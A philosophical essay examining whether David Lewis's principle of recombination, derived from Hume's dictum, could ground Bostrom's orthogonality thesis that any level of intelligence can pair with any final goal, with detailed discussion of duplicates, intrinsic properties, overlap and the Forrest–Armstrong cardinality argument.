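# Lewis's Principle of Recombination Applied to Goals and Cognitive Capacities

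## The claim that any goal can go with any intelligence, and an argument for it from Lewis

The principle of recombination is the metaphysical claim that anything can coexist with anything else, and can exist without it, provided the things are distinct and fit together in one spacetime. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) developed it from David Hume's idea that there are no necessary connections between distinct existences.

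The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any degree of intelligence could go with more or less any ultimate aim, so a brilliant mind might care only about something trivial. Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*.

The claim about minds looks like an instance of Lewis's principle that distinct things can always go together. If intelligence and aims are distinct, as they seem to be, then any aim can go with any intelligence. Bostrom did not argue this way, and the inference is harder to justify than it looks, because a mind's aims and its intelligence are not separate objects in the way a cup and a saucer are.

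### Possible worlds and two kinds of possibility

Philosophers usually discuss such claims in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, which *Varieties of Modality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) calls a "maximally specific" way. The actual world is one of them. Something is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, and necessary if it is true in all of them. *Possible Worlds*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives the example of John, whose only pets are two dogs. All his pets are mammals, but this is not necessary, since he has a canary in some other possible world.

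Physical possibility is possibility given the actual laws of nature. A train travelling at 150 miles an hour is physically possible, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality*. A particle that outruns light is physically impossible, but the same article counts it as metaphysically possible: the laws could have been different, and in some world with different laws particles do move that fast. (Some philosophers deny this, because they think the laws of nature hold in every possible world.)

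Metaphysical possibility is possibility in the widest sense that is not merely verbal. A description can be free of contradiction and still describe nothing that could exist. For example, "gold with atomic number 78" is not a contradiction in terms, and someone who knew no chemistry could suppose that gold has that number. But many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, hold that no possible world contains such gold, because a substance with atomic number 78 would be platinum.

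### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom asks readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. He writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more ...".

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". "Reasoning capacity" is a less loaded name for it. His best-known illustrations are artificial minds with a single fundamental goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or calculating the digits of pi forever. In this narrow sense, the sand-counter is intelligent to the extent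 that it is good at finding ways to get sand counted. The definition deliberately leaves out whether sand is worth counting.

Bostrom uses a case from Derek Parfit to show how much his narrow definition of intelligence leaves out. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent, since his planning might be impeccable. In the blog essay *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), Danaher objects that if Parfit's example works, it works because someone very skilled at prediction and planning could not maintain such an attitude towards his own future self. In that case, the narrow definition does not protect Bostrom's claim. The objection is fair, but it depends on the example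 working, and Danaher admits he does not know whether it does.

Bostrom says "more or less" to allow for some exceptions, which he thinks are minor. They involve memory, how a goal must be integrated into an agent's decisions, and minds that alter themselves.

Readers have interpreted the main clause in several ways. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that almost any pairing is possible from two stronger claims. One is that there is a substantial chance of an artificial mind having unfriendly goals. The other is that intelligence and goals are almost wholly independent, so that you can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence. The essay concludes that Bostrom's arguments support only the possibility claim, which seems right. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible,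 and that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal would be easy in practice.

The confusion is still easy to fall into. In a small poll reported in the essay, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals, though some of them may have meant only that neither strictly implies the other. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the thesis as the absence of any "intrinsic relationship" between the two, which sounds like independence. He then explains that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular goal, which is only a claim about possibility. Taylor also finds the nearly identical sentence in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* ambiguous.

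The claim is also ambiguous about the agent's environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, that more or less every pair of intelligence level and final goal is compatible in any environment, from a weak thesis, that each such pair is compatible in some environment. The paper's counterexamples depend on the agent's environment, so they count against the strong thesis but not the weak one.

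An argument from recombination could support only the weak thesis about bare possibility, since the principle implies only that a suitable world exists. The argument would have to establish what this report calls *free pairing*: for every level of reasoning capacity and every final goal, there is a possible world in which some agent has both.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values as highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve organisms' needs, so what a creature learns depends on what it needs. This may well be true of every intelligence that has evolved, but it would refute free pairing only if intelligence could not exist without such a history in any possible world, which is a much stronger claim.

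### What Bostrom rests it on

Bostrom offers fairly little direct support for the thesis. He remarks that one can "easily conceive" of a machine with a goal like sand-counting. He adds that a search for the best means can serve any end, so the same planning ability would be useful whatever the goal. He also compares his thesis with the Humean theory of motivation.

The remark about conceiving is natural but is weak evidence, because conceivability is disputed as a guide to possibility. For example, a person can seem to conceive of gold with the wrong atomic number when he is really imagining another metal that looks like gold. Someone who pictures a superb reasoner devoted to sand may likewise have pictured only something that behaves in certain ways, and assumed that it has both the capacity and the goal. That assumption may be correct, but being able to picture the behavior does not establish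 it.

The point about search is better because it gives a reason why one kind of skill might be neutral between goals, and it is probably what persuades most people. But the claim that planning can serve *any* goal is already close to the claim that a planner could have any goal, and someone who doubts the thesis will want to know why they should accept the second along with the first.

This leaves the Humean theory of motivation, the view that beliefs alone do not move us to act. In his 1988 paper *Desire as belief*, Lewis writes that "we are moved entirely by desire", and that we tend to do what will serve our desires according to our beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives an example. A woman may judge that an antibiotic is the best cure for an infection and not be moved by that judgement. She takes the antibiotic if she also believes that she has the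 infection and either wants to be cured or judges that she ought to treat it. A Humean will say that even the judgement that she ought to treat it moves her only if she also has some relevant desire.

Bostrom uses the Humean theory of motivation to answer the objection that enough intelligence might bring certain beliefs, for instance about what is good, and that those beliefs might bring motives. If the theory is right, beliefs alone don't produce motives. Bostrom says that his thesis can draw support from the theory without presupposing it, and he lists other ways the thesis could hold. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motives its beliefs produced. High intelligence might not require the motivating beliefs. Or a system might be so alien that it had nothing much like beliefs or desires, and yet someone could build it to pursue any given goal. Danaher objects,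 with some justification, that this last suggestion does little more than restate the thesis.

### From needing a desire to having any desire

If the Humean theory is true in every possible world, then in every world, whoever acts has some desire. It does not follow that any goal can go with any intelligence.

Suppose that all agents above a certain level of reasoning capacity wanted their own survival for its own sake, and could want nothing else for its own sake. The Humean theory would still be true of them, because their beliefs could not move them to act without that desire. But a superb reasoner who cared only about sand would be impossible. The theory rules out one way that intelligence might determine goals, namely through belief, but it leaves open whether there are others.

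A stronger version of the theory does not rule out the imagined survivors either. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) claims both that action needs desire and that reasoning can change a desire as its conclusion only if a desire is among its premises. If so, a mind with no desires could not reason its way to a goal. The imagined survivors do not break that rule, because their desire to survive comes with the capacity and not from reasoning.

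Sinhababu also defends the Humean theory only as a truth about human beings and the actions they are psychologically capable of, and he says he does not think it is a necessary truth. Bostrom cites him, along with Michael Smith and Lewis, as a recent defender of the theory. This citation gives Bostrom less support than it appears to, because a truth about human psychology cannot show what goals are open to every possible agent.

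The missing premise would have to be that nothing ties a level of reasoning capacity to a particular range of goals, whether through belief or in some other way. Danaher noticed the same gap when reconstructing Bostrom's argument. In his reconstruction, Bostrom stipulates that if two parameters are orthogonal, one can vary without the other having to, adds that intelligence and final goals are orthogonal, and concludes that any level of intelligence can coexist with any goal. The argument depends on the claim that intelligence and final goals are orthogonal, and Danaher observes that Bostrom gives no formal defence of it and replies to objections instead.

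Even the stipulation, as it stands, does not guarantee that every goal can go with every level of intelligence. Suppose there were only two levels of intelligence, low and high, and two goals, sand and survival, and that every pairing was possible except high intelligence with sand. Intelligence could then vary while the goal stayed fixed at survival, and the goal could vary while intelligence stayed low.

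In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a narrower version of the thesis by describing superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals. These include AIXI, a theoretical reasoner that could never be built, and others that he thinks are physically possible. For each agent or design, he has to persuade us that it really has the goal and the intelligence he describes. An argument from Lewis's principle, if it succeeds, would cover every combination of goal and intelligence at once, because it relies on a general truth about what can exist with what.

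### The argument from recombination

The argument, reconstructed from Lewis's principle and Bostrom's thesis, runs as follows.

(1) Distinct existences can be freely recombined, subject to Lewis's proviso that they fit in a possible spacetime.

(2) A final goal and a level of reasoning capacity are distinct existences.

(3) The proviso is met.

(4) So every pairing of a final goal with a level of reasoning capacity is possible.

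Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form. Bostrom does not cite recombination in support of his thesis, and the work by Lewis that he does cite is the 1988 paper on motivation. The closest published passage seems to be the opening of *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004), an article on a different subject. Hájek and Pettit begin from Hume's rejection of necessary connections between distinct existences and remark that he was as wary of them among psychological states as among external events. They then apply the point to beliefs and desires, claiming that no belief rationally requires a corresponding desire and no desire a corresponding belief.

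This is recognisably the same idea, but it falls short of the argument above in two ways. First, it is about beliefs rather than reasoning capacities, and two agents might share most of their beliefs but differ greatly in how well they plan. Second, Hájek and Pettit discuss what *rationality* requires, and an irrational agent can break such a requirement, so it need not make any pairing impossible.

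Lewis came close to joining the two ideas. In a passage that appears in *Desire Expectation Invariance*, he described his opponent's main thesis as a claim of necessary connection between what people believe to be good and what they desire. He had published the principle of recombination two years earlier, and on its face it forbids such connections. Yet he attacked the thesis with decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational belief and desire, and tried to show that an agent who obeyed the thesis could not revise her beliefs properly. His choice of argument is limited evidence of how he viewed the principle, because recombination could hardly refute a claim about how an ideally rational agent must be. But it does suggest that a defender of the principle need not think that applying it to questions about the mind is enough to settle them.

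The argument also assumes that each goal and each level of capacity occurs in some possible world, independently of the pairing, because recombination only rearranges what possible worlds already contain. It can't pair a goal that nobody could have, with any degree of intelligence. The assumption is modest for sand-counting, but less so for "any goal" without restriction.

Premise (1) raises the questions of what exactly Lewis's principle permits and why anyone should believe it. Premise (3) depends on how much room a mind needs. If some goal were so complicated that no possible spacetime could hold an agent able to represent it, the proviso would fail for that goal.

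The argument depends most on premise (2). It is unclear what "distinct" has to mean for the principle to apply, and whether a goal and a capacity can be distinct in that sense, since they are features of one agent and not two separate objects. A world with one highly intelligent agent and another, unintelligent agent that loves sand contains both the capacity and the goal, but it does not show that a single agent could have both. The premise may also be false if having a goal partly consists in reasoning in certain ways, or if some beliefs, or rational agency itself, require certain goals.

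Even if all three premises are true, (4) concerns only metaphysical possibility, the sense in which a particle could travel faster than light. Whether a sand-counting genius could exist under the actual laws of nature is a question about physical possibility. To answer it using (4), we need a reason to think that such a genius is physically possible if it is metaphysically possible.

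## Hume's denial of necessary connections and Lewis's principle of recombination

The premise about free recombination derives from a discussion of cause and effect by the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776). In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume asks how someone who sees a flame comes to expect heat. He answers that we remember that heat has always accompanied flames before. He denies that we find heat implied in the nature of the flame, writing that "there is no object, which implies the existence of any other" if we consider the objects in themselves.

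Hume argues that if the flame implied the heat, we would contradict ourselves in conceiving of one without the other. But "all distinct ideas are separable", so we can keep the idea of the flame and replace the idea of heat with any other. A few paragraphs later he adds that forming a clear idea of something is "an undeniable argument for its possibility", so a flame without heat is possible.

Clay sets out the reasoning step by step in *Hume's Separability Principle, his Dictum, and their Implications*. Suppose that x and y are distinct and that, necessarily, if x exists then y exists.

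- It is then impossible for x to exist without y.
- Whatever we can clearly conceive is possible, so we cannot conceive of x existing without y.
- But we can conceive of any distinct thing without conceiving of the other.
- And if we can conceive of x without conceiving of y, we can conceive of x existing while y does not.

The second and fourth steps contradict each other, so no such x and y exist.

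The argument is valid but not very convincing today. It depends on conceivability being a reliable guide to possibility, which the case of gold with the wrong atomic number puts in doubt. The fourth step is also doubtful. Someone can think of water without thinking of hydrogen, but it doesn't follow that he can conceive of water with no hydrogen in it. Modern defenders of Hume's conclusion generally do not accept his argument, so they need another reason to believe the conclusion.

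The conclusion is now called Hume's dictum. The usual modern wording, from the philosopher Jessica Wilson, is that there are no metaphysically necessary connections between distinct, intrinsically typed entities. "Intrinsically typed" means that we sort the entities by what they are like in themselves. Without that restriction the dictum would be obviously false. An aunt is a distinct person from her niece, for example, yet no aunt can exist without a niece or nephew. This is only because we call someone an aunt on account of her relatives.

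"Distinct" also has to mean more than "not identical". Jessica Wilson (2010), in *From constitutional necessities to causal necessities*, lists necessary connections that Humeans and their opponents both accept, such as those between a set and its members, a whole and its parts, and a specific shade and the broader colour it belongs to. Many would add connections between certain physical and mental states. The things connected in these cases are at most partly distinct, and Humeans apply the dictum only to wholly distinct things, though Wilson doubts that they can defend this difference in treatment. Any argument about goals should therefore allow for the possibility that a Humean accepts some necessary connections involving mental states without giving up the dictum.

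### Lewis's statement of the principle

Lewis gave his version in section 1.8 of *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). The book defends the view that other possible worlds are concrete universes, just as real as ours but not related to it in space or time. On this view, talking donkeys are possible only if one of these universes contains them. So Lewis needed some assurance that there are enough universes to cover every possibility.

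Lewis once thought he could express the plenitude of worlds by saying that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. But as Peter van Inwagen pointed out, Lewis identified ways a world could be with worlds, so the sentence means only that every world is identical to some world. Lewis conceded that this would be true even if there were only seventeen worlds, or none.

Lewis's replacement was the principle of recombination. The rough idea, as quoted in *Plenitude and Recombination* (Wilson 2021), is that "anything can coexist with anything else", at least if the two occupy different positions in spacetime, and that "anything can fail to coexist with anything else". Lewis gives an example of each. He thinks possibilities are missing if dragons and unicorns are each possible but no world has one next to the other, or if a talking head can exist attached to a human body but never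 on its own.

The talking head is the more useful example for thinking about minds. A head and the rest of the body belong to one organism and keep each other alive, yet Lewis treats them as distinct because they have no parts in common. So a goal and a capacity are not exempt from the principle merely because they belong to one agent. However, a head is a part of a person, whereas a goal seems more like a feature of one, and Lewis states the principle in terms of things and their parts.

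The argument for free pairing needs both halves of the principle. One possible world contains a brilliant mathematician who wants only to prove theorems, and another contains a dim creature that wants only to have sand counted. To get a brilliant sand-counter, we have to keep the mathematician's capacity without her goal of proving theorems, which requires the claim that things can fail to coexist. Then we have to combine her capacity with the creature's goal, which requires the claim that things can coexist.

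### Why Lewis speaks of duplicates

Lewis's worlds have no parts in common, so the dragon in one world can't also be in the unicorn's world. So he claims instead that some world contains duplicates of both. But there is a better reason to talk about duplicates, and it applies even to philosophers who think the same thing can exist in several worlds.

Many philosophers believe that a person could not have had different parents. If so, I could not have existed unless my parents had existed at some time, although they and I are distinct. In *Recombination and intrinsicality*, Cameron (2008) points out that Lewis also has to allow that such claims can be true. For Lewis, what I could have been depends on my "counterparts", the people in other worlds who resemble me closely enough to represent me, and having the right parents may be part of that resemblance. On either view, the claim that any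 *thing* can exist without any other looks false.

A duplicate of me avoids the problem. It is metaphysically possible for someone exactly like me in every cell to form by chance in an otherwise empty region. If my origins are essential to me, he would not be me, but his intrinsic character doesn't require my parents or anyone like them to exist.

Segal (2015), in *Half-Hearted Humeanism*, applies the same reasoning in the opposite direction, using the example of Bob and his mother, Jane. Jane could have existed without ever producing any ova. Perhaps Bob could not have existed alongside such a Jane, but an exact duplicate of him could have.

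Stating the principle in terms of duplicates weakens it, because it then implies nothing about what could have happened to Bob himself. This doesn't affect the argument about goals, because free pairing requires only that some agent has both the goal and the capacity, whether or not it is an agent we started with.

### What "intrinsic" and "duplicate" mean

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has, in Stephen Yablo's phrase, "regardless of what may be going on outside of itself". Being two metres tall is intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room is not. Two things are duplicates if they have exactly the same intrinsic properties. Two coins fresh from the same die are nearly duplicates, even if one is in a museum and the other in a shop till.

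The principle must be limited to intrinsic properties because a thing's extrinsic properties constrain the rest of the world. Segal observes that no world contains both a thing that coexists with a dinosaur and a thing such that there never was or will be a dinosaur. Nobody would count this impossibility as a mysterious necessary connection.

Rae Langton and Lewis tried to define "intrinsic" more exactly. They call a thing *accompanied* if something exists that is not part of it, and *lonely* otherwise. A property is independent of accompaniment if four things are possible: a lonely thing has it, an accompanied thing has it, a lonely thing lacks it, and an accompanied thing lacks it. Being a cube meets all four conditions. Being an aunt does not, because a lonely thing could not be an aunt, and neither does being lonely, because an accompanied thing could not be lonely.

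Some properties pass the test without being intrinsic. One example is the property of being either a lonely cube or an accompanied non-cube. Lonely cubes and accompanied spheres have it, while lonely spheres and accompanied cubes lack it, so it passes all four parts of the test. But a lonely cube would lose it if anything else came into existence. Langton and Lewis therefore exclude "disjunctive" properties, which we can express as an either-or of natural properties but which are not natural themselves, and the negations of such properties. They call the remaining properties that pass the test *basic intrinsic* properties. Duplicates are things that share all their basic intrinsic properties, and an intrinsic property is one on which duplicates never differ.

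Cameron objects that nobody could be justified in accepting this definition without already being justified in accepting recombination, and vice versa. Segal does without the definition by taking the notion of a duplicate as understood and defining an intrinsic property as one on which no two possible duplicates differ. This is enough to state the principle.

An agent's goals may not be wholly intrinsic to it. Suppose a machine wants someone to count the sand on Boracay. A duplicate of that machine, in a world with no Philippines, might go through the same motions, but it is hard to see how its goal could be about Boracay. If it couldn't be, the original goal depends partly on the machine's surroundings, and duplicating the machine alone does not reproduce that goal. This is probably a small problem for free pairing. A defender can also put a duplicate of the island into the new world, and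 the new machine will then want the sand on that island counted. And some goals, like calculating the digits of pi, don't seem to depend on any particular place.

### Stating the principle exactly

Cameron formulates the principle roughly as follows. If we take any wholly distinct things (things with no parts in common) and choose a number above zero for each, then some world contains that many duplicates of each thing and nothing that lies wholly outside all the duplicates, "size and space permitting". The last phrase is Cameron's version of Lewis's proviso that everything has to fit into a possible spacetime.

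If we apply this to a single thing and choose the number one, we get what Cameron calls *Lonely Duplicate*: for anything at all, some world contains a duplicate of it and nothing else except the duplicate's parts. In symbols:

∀x ∃w ∃y (Iyw & Dyx & ∀z (Izw → z ≤ y))

Here Iyw means that y belongs to world w, Dyx means that y is a duplicate of x, and z ≤ y means that z is a part of y, where everything counts as a part of itself. The formula means that for every x there is a world w containing a duplicate y of x, and everything in w is part of y. It follows from the longer principle because anything in w that extended beyond y would have a part wholly outside y, which the longer principle rules out.

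Lonely Duplicate is a strong reading of "anything can fail to coexist with anything else". On a weaker reading, for any two distinct things, a duplicate of one can exist without a duplicate of the other. Cameron says Lewis meant the stronger reading.

In his *Postscript to "Principles of Plenitude"*, Bricker (2016) thinks Lewis was wrong to treat the claim that a thing could exist entirely alone as part of a combinatorial view of possibility. If a person existed alone in this sense, there would not even be empty space around her, so spacetime would have to be exactly the shape of her life. Whether spacetime could be finite and bounded in that way is controversial, and a principle about rearranging things should not settle it. This seems right, but the argument about goals needs only the weaker claim that a sand-counting genius could lack the goals that usually go with her kind of mind.

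Cameron's wording also omits how things can be arranged within a world. It implies that a dragon and a unicorn can share a world, but not that they can stand side by side. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on possible worlds adds that the duplicates can occur in any spatiotemporal arrangement. This addition matters for minds because, if one part of a brain held the goal and another part did the planning, the two parts would have to be in the same head, not just the same universe.

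### Why the things must not overlap

Schwarz, in *The Principle of Recombination for Individuals*, shows that a simple principle of recombination fails for objects that have parts in common. If, for any objects, there were a world containing exactly as many duplicates of each as we like, there would be a world with exactly three duplicates of Berlin and exactly two of Kreuzberg. But no such world exists, because Kreuzberg is a district of Berlin, so every duplicate of Berlin contains a duplicate of Kreuzberg, and a world with three duplicates of Berlin has at least three of Kreuzberg.

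We could try to save the principle by reading "two" as "at least two". Schwarz replies that this makes the principle too weak. It would then be true even if every world contained a copy of everything, so we could never use it to show that something can be absent.

Requiring the things to be wholly distinct rules out Berlin and Kreuzberg. This requirement uses a stricter sense of "distinct" than one Clay discusses in connection with Hume. In the weaker sense, which follows a proposal by Hsueh Qu, two things are "really different" if they are not identical and neither is part of the other. A thing made up of A, B and C is then really different from one made up of C, D and E. Each can exist without the other, for example if D and E are missing. But because they share C, the whole of one can't exist without any part of the other, so free recombination fails for them.

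Even whole distinctness doesn't solve every counting problem. Suppose another planet has a perfect replica of Kreuzberg. The replica shares no part with Berlin, yet no world has three Berlins and exactly two duplicates of the replica. Bricker discusses such cases, where one thing duplicates part of another. He thinks it would be a mistake to exclude these pairs from the principle, because the two things are distinct and Hume's dictum ought to cover them.

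Schwarz's solution is to count pieces. If we ask for three Berlins, two New Yorks and one Kreuzberg, some world divides completely into six separate pieces, one for each duplicate requested. That world contains four Kreuzbergs, one in each Berlin and one by itself, which the principle allows. Schwarz's earlier post, *A better Principle of Recombination?*, suggests a simpler principle: for any distinct parts of any worlds, some world contains duplicates of all of them and nothing else. This version is enough for most purposes, including the argument about goals.

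This matters for that argument because the principle does not apply to things that overlap. If the parts of an agent that give it its goal are also among the parts that make it intelligent, the goal and the intelligence may be related as Kreuzberg is to Berlin. We could not then assume that the intelligence can stay the same while the goal changes.

### Independence and the range of possibilities

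Alastair Wilson distinguishes two uses of the principle of recombination. One is to assert independence by denying necessary connections between distinct things, which only requires the principle to be true of whatever worlds there are. The other, generative use is to work out what range of worlds we can build from some basic elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this generative use to certain axioms of set theory, from which we can derive what further sets there are once we have some sets.

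An example from Bricker shows how much these uses can differ. Suppose all the worlds we start with are made of copies of a single kind of atom, in various arrangements. Cutting and pasting will then give us only more arrangements of atoms of that kind. The atoms would all be independent of one another, as Hume's dictum requires, but no world would contain any other kind of matter.

The argument about goals assumes that each goal and each level of capacity occurs somewhere. It relies on the principle only for the claim that they are independent, meaning that nothing stops them from occurring together.

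The generative use of the principle doesn't by itself establish that there could be a genius who cares only about sand. Brains and computers consist of particles, and the principle implies that duplicates of particles can occur in any arrangement that fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article suggests that we might get talking donkeys in this way, and calls the idea "not entirely implausible". The genius is a harder case, because recombination supplies the arrangements but doesn't determine which of them amount to a mind with a given goal and a given capacity. If high intelligence did bring certain goals with it, every arrangement that amounted to a genius would have those goals, even though the particles could still occur in any arrangement that fits. So an argument from recombination has to treat goals and capacities themselves as the things that recombine.

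Lewis knew that the principle doesn't generate every possibility. "We can't get the alien possibilities just by re-arranging non-alien ones", he wrote. By "alien" he meant kinds of thing and property that are absent from our world and couldn't be produced by combining anything in it. Wilson finds two further limits in Lewis's letters from 1983. Lewis accepted that there could be a world with a five-dimensional spacetime, but "wouldn't want to be driven to it just by Recombination". He also noted that a magnitude might have a value that doesn't occur in the worlds we start from, like a missing shade of blue.

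The missing shade of blue is a problem for free pairing because free pairing concerns *every* level of reasoning capacity. Suppose we know that there could be agents at two levels, one a little cleverer than the other. Recombination does not seem to give us an agent halfway between them, any more than it gives us a shade of blue between two others. Perhaps we could build the missing level by adding or removing parts of a mind we already have, but that depends on what a level of capacity consists in.

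### Accepting the principle without Lewis's worlds

The argument does not depend on Lewis's concrete universes, which few philosophers believe in. Segal, who thinks that only the actual world is real, states the principle in terms of ways for a thing to be, without mentioning other universes or their inhabitants. On this version, for any complete intrinsic ways of being, each of which something could have, it is possible for things to be all of those ways together, as many times over as you like and in any arrangement.

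The metaphysician David Armstrong (not the Armstrong who describes superintelligent agents) defended the dictum while rejecting Lewis's accounts of laws and causation. Segal says the dictum is much more widely accepted than those accounts, but he argues that Armstrong's combination is inconsistent. If Segal is right, anyone who relies on recombination must also deny that laws and causes hold the world together. This is a substantial commitment, though it does not require accepting concrete worlds.

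Caulton (2024), in *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology*, draws on physics to defend the dictum. A physical theory describes a range of states that a system could be in, and its laws of motion then determine which states follow which. Caulton proposes that we get this range by letting each independent feature of the things in the theory vary freely. An extra fact that ruled out some of the combinations would be suspect, because it would leave fewer possibilities than the things themselves allow.

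*Humean Supervenience in the Light of Contemporary Science* (2009) argues that recombination fails for entangled particles. When two electrons are in the singlet state, we can specify their spin only for the pair, and neither electron has a spin state of its own. But this doesn't seem to refute Hume's dictum. Caulton notes that if the dictum were true and the only external relations between things were spatiotemporal, then the intrinsic character of a region would depend entirely on its parts and how they are arranged. Entanglement shows that it doesn't, so at least one of the two assumptions is false. A Humean can keep the dictum by accepting entanglement as a further relation between the electrons.

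The electrons still show that a whole can have features that we cannot divide among its parts. If a mind's goals and its reasoning capacity were both features of this kind, we could not separate them by duplicating and rearranging the mind's parts.

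## The condition "size and shape permitting"

Lewis claims that anything can coexist with anything else, on the condition "size and shape permitting" (quoted in Morris, 2001, *The Metaphysician's Free Lunch*). Duplicates of the things in question must all fit into some possible spacetime. If the largest possible space were the size of a stable, a dragon and a unicorn might each fit into it but not both together, and Lewis would not have to say that they could coexist.

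The proviso excludes only combinations that no possible spacetime has room for. Lewis counts every other combination as possible, even if it is bizarre or contrary to every actual law of nature. He leaves the question of which spacetimes are possible largely to mathematics. He suggests that there is a world for every spacetime in some suitable class of mathematical structures, but he doesn't say which class.

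### Why the principle needs a limit

Lewis included the proviso, which isn't needed for dragons and unicorns, because of an argument that Peter Forrest and David Armstrong published in 1984 as an objection to his theory of possible worlds. According to Bricker's *All Worlds in One* (2018), Lewis thought the argument was sound but not an objection to his theory, because it refuted only a principle of recombination with no proviso, which he did not accept.

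Lewis's version begins by supposing that there is no limit, so that for any possible things, some world contains a separate duplicate of each. For Lewis, worlds are themselves things, so there must be a world, which he calls the big world, that contains separate duplicates of all the worlds. Let K be the number of electrons in the big world.

If we keep at least one of these electrons and delete the rest, what remains is also a possible world, because distinct things can fail to coexist. There seems to be one such variant for each choice of which electrons to keep. The big world contains a separate duplicate of every world, including all these variants, so it must have at least as many electrons as all the variants put together.

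Suppose the big world had only three electrons, a, b and c. There are seven ways to choose at least one of them: a, b, c, ab, ac, bc and abc. Three of these variants have one electron, three have two, and one has three, which makes twelve electrons in all. So a world with three electrons would have to contain at least twelve. Starting with twelve electrons doesn't help, because they give 4,095 variants, which contain 24,576 electrons in total.

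No finite number will work, but an infinite number might seem to. An infinite world can contain a copy of itself and have something left over. Bricker mentions a world in which the same epoch repeats forever. If we remove the first epoch, the remainder is a duplicate of the whole. Adding up infinite numbers also does not always give a larger number. If we had an endless list of worlds, each with an endless list of electrons, we could arrange all the electrons in a single endless list. So the addition argument that works against the three-electron world does not work against an infinite one.

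The infinite case needs Cantor's theorem, which states that any collection, finite or infinite, has more subcollections than members. Suppose we could match every electron with a selection of electrons and leave no selection out. Let D be the selection of all electrons that do not belong to the selection they are matched with. If some electron d were matched with D, then d would belong to D if and only if it did not belong to D, which is a contradiction. So no electron is matched with D, and the matching leaves out at least one selection.

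There are therefore 2^K selections of electrons, or 2^K − 1 without the empty one, which is more than K whenever K is greater than one. Each variant contains at least one electron, and the duplicates of the variants inside the big world do not overlap. So the big world contains at least 2^K − 1 electrons, which contradicts its having only K. The proviso avoids this contradiction because we can deny that any possible spacetime has room for the big world.

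### A gap in the argument

Nolan (1996), in *Recombination unbound*, argues that the argument fails at the step from different selections of electrons to different worlds. If the three electrons are exactly alike and equally far apart, a world in which only a remains is exactly like a world in which only b remains, and Lewis need not count them as two. Russell and Hawthorne (2017), in *Possible Patterns*, give the example of two marbles, Mary and Marvin. On Lewis's view, a single world with one red marble can represent both the possibility that only Mary is red and the possibility that only Marvin is, because the red marble in that world can be a counterpart of either.

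If so, the seven selections give only three worlds, with one, two and three electrons. These worlds contain six electrons in total, which is still too many for a world with three. But if K is infinite, the total need not exceed K. Selections from K electrons come in at most K different sizes, so there may be only K variants, each with at most K electrons.

Bricker accepts that this is a gap but thinks other plausible claims about what is possible can fill it. One is that any possible spacetime could contain atoms (things with no smaller parts) no two of which are exactly alike. We can then apply the argument to a world that has the structure of the big world but is full of such atoms. Every selection now leaves a different assortment of atoms behind, so different selections give different worlds.

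Bricker has another repair for people who doubt that there could be so many kinds of atom. It seems possible for time to consist of any finite number of separate instants, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to stop at the finite numbers. The ordinal numbers continue the series 1, 2, 3 beyond them, and there are more than K ordinals of size K or less. Suppose that for each of these ordinals there is a world whose instants follow one another in that order. Then there are more than K worlds with different structures, and a big world with K atoms cannot hold copies of them all.

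Both repairs use premises that do not follow from recombination, so someone who wants unlimited recombination could reject them. But it would be odd to defend unlimited recombination by limiting how many kinds of atom there could be or how long a series of instants could last.

### Too many worlds to form a set

Nolan recommends keeping the unrestricted principle and accepting that there are too many possible worlds to form a set. *Williamson's Many Necessary Existents* (Sider 2009) presents the simplest version of Nolan's reason for thinking there are too many. Suppose that for every cardinal number (the finite or infinite size of a set), there could be that many things that are not sets. If all such possible things formed a set, it would have some cardinal number of members. But there is always a larger cardinal number, and some world would contain that many non-sets. The set would have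 to include all of them, which is impossible because there are more of them than the set has members.

This is a problem for Lewis because he identifies a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true, so a necessary truth is the set of all worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Problems for Concretism* points out that if there is no such set, there are no necessary propositions of this kind.

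Bricker agrees with Nolan that the worlds do not form a set, but he denies that this saves the unrestricted principle. A world with copies of all the worlds would have too many atoms to form a set, but it would still have more combinations of atoms than atoms, so we could restate the argument without mentioning sets. (Like the original, the restated argument needs further claims about kinds of atom or lengths of time.) In Bricker's view, for every cardinal number there is a world with exactly that many atoms, but no world has more atoms than every cardinal number. So worlds have no largest size, and no world is large enough to hold copies of all the others.

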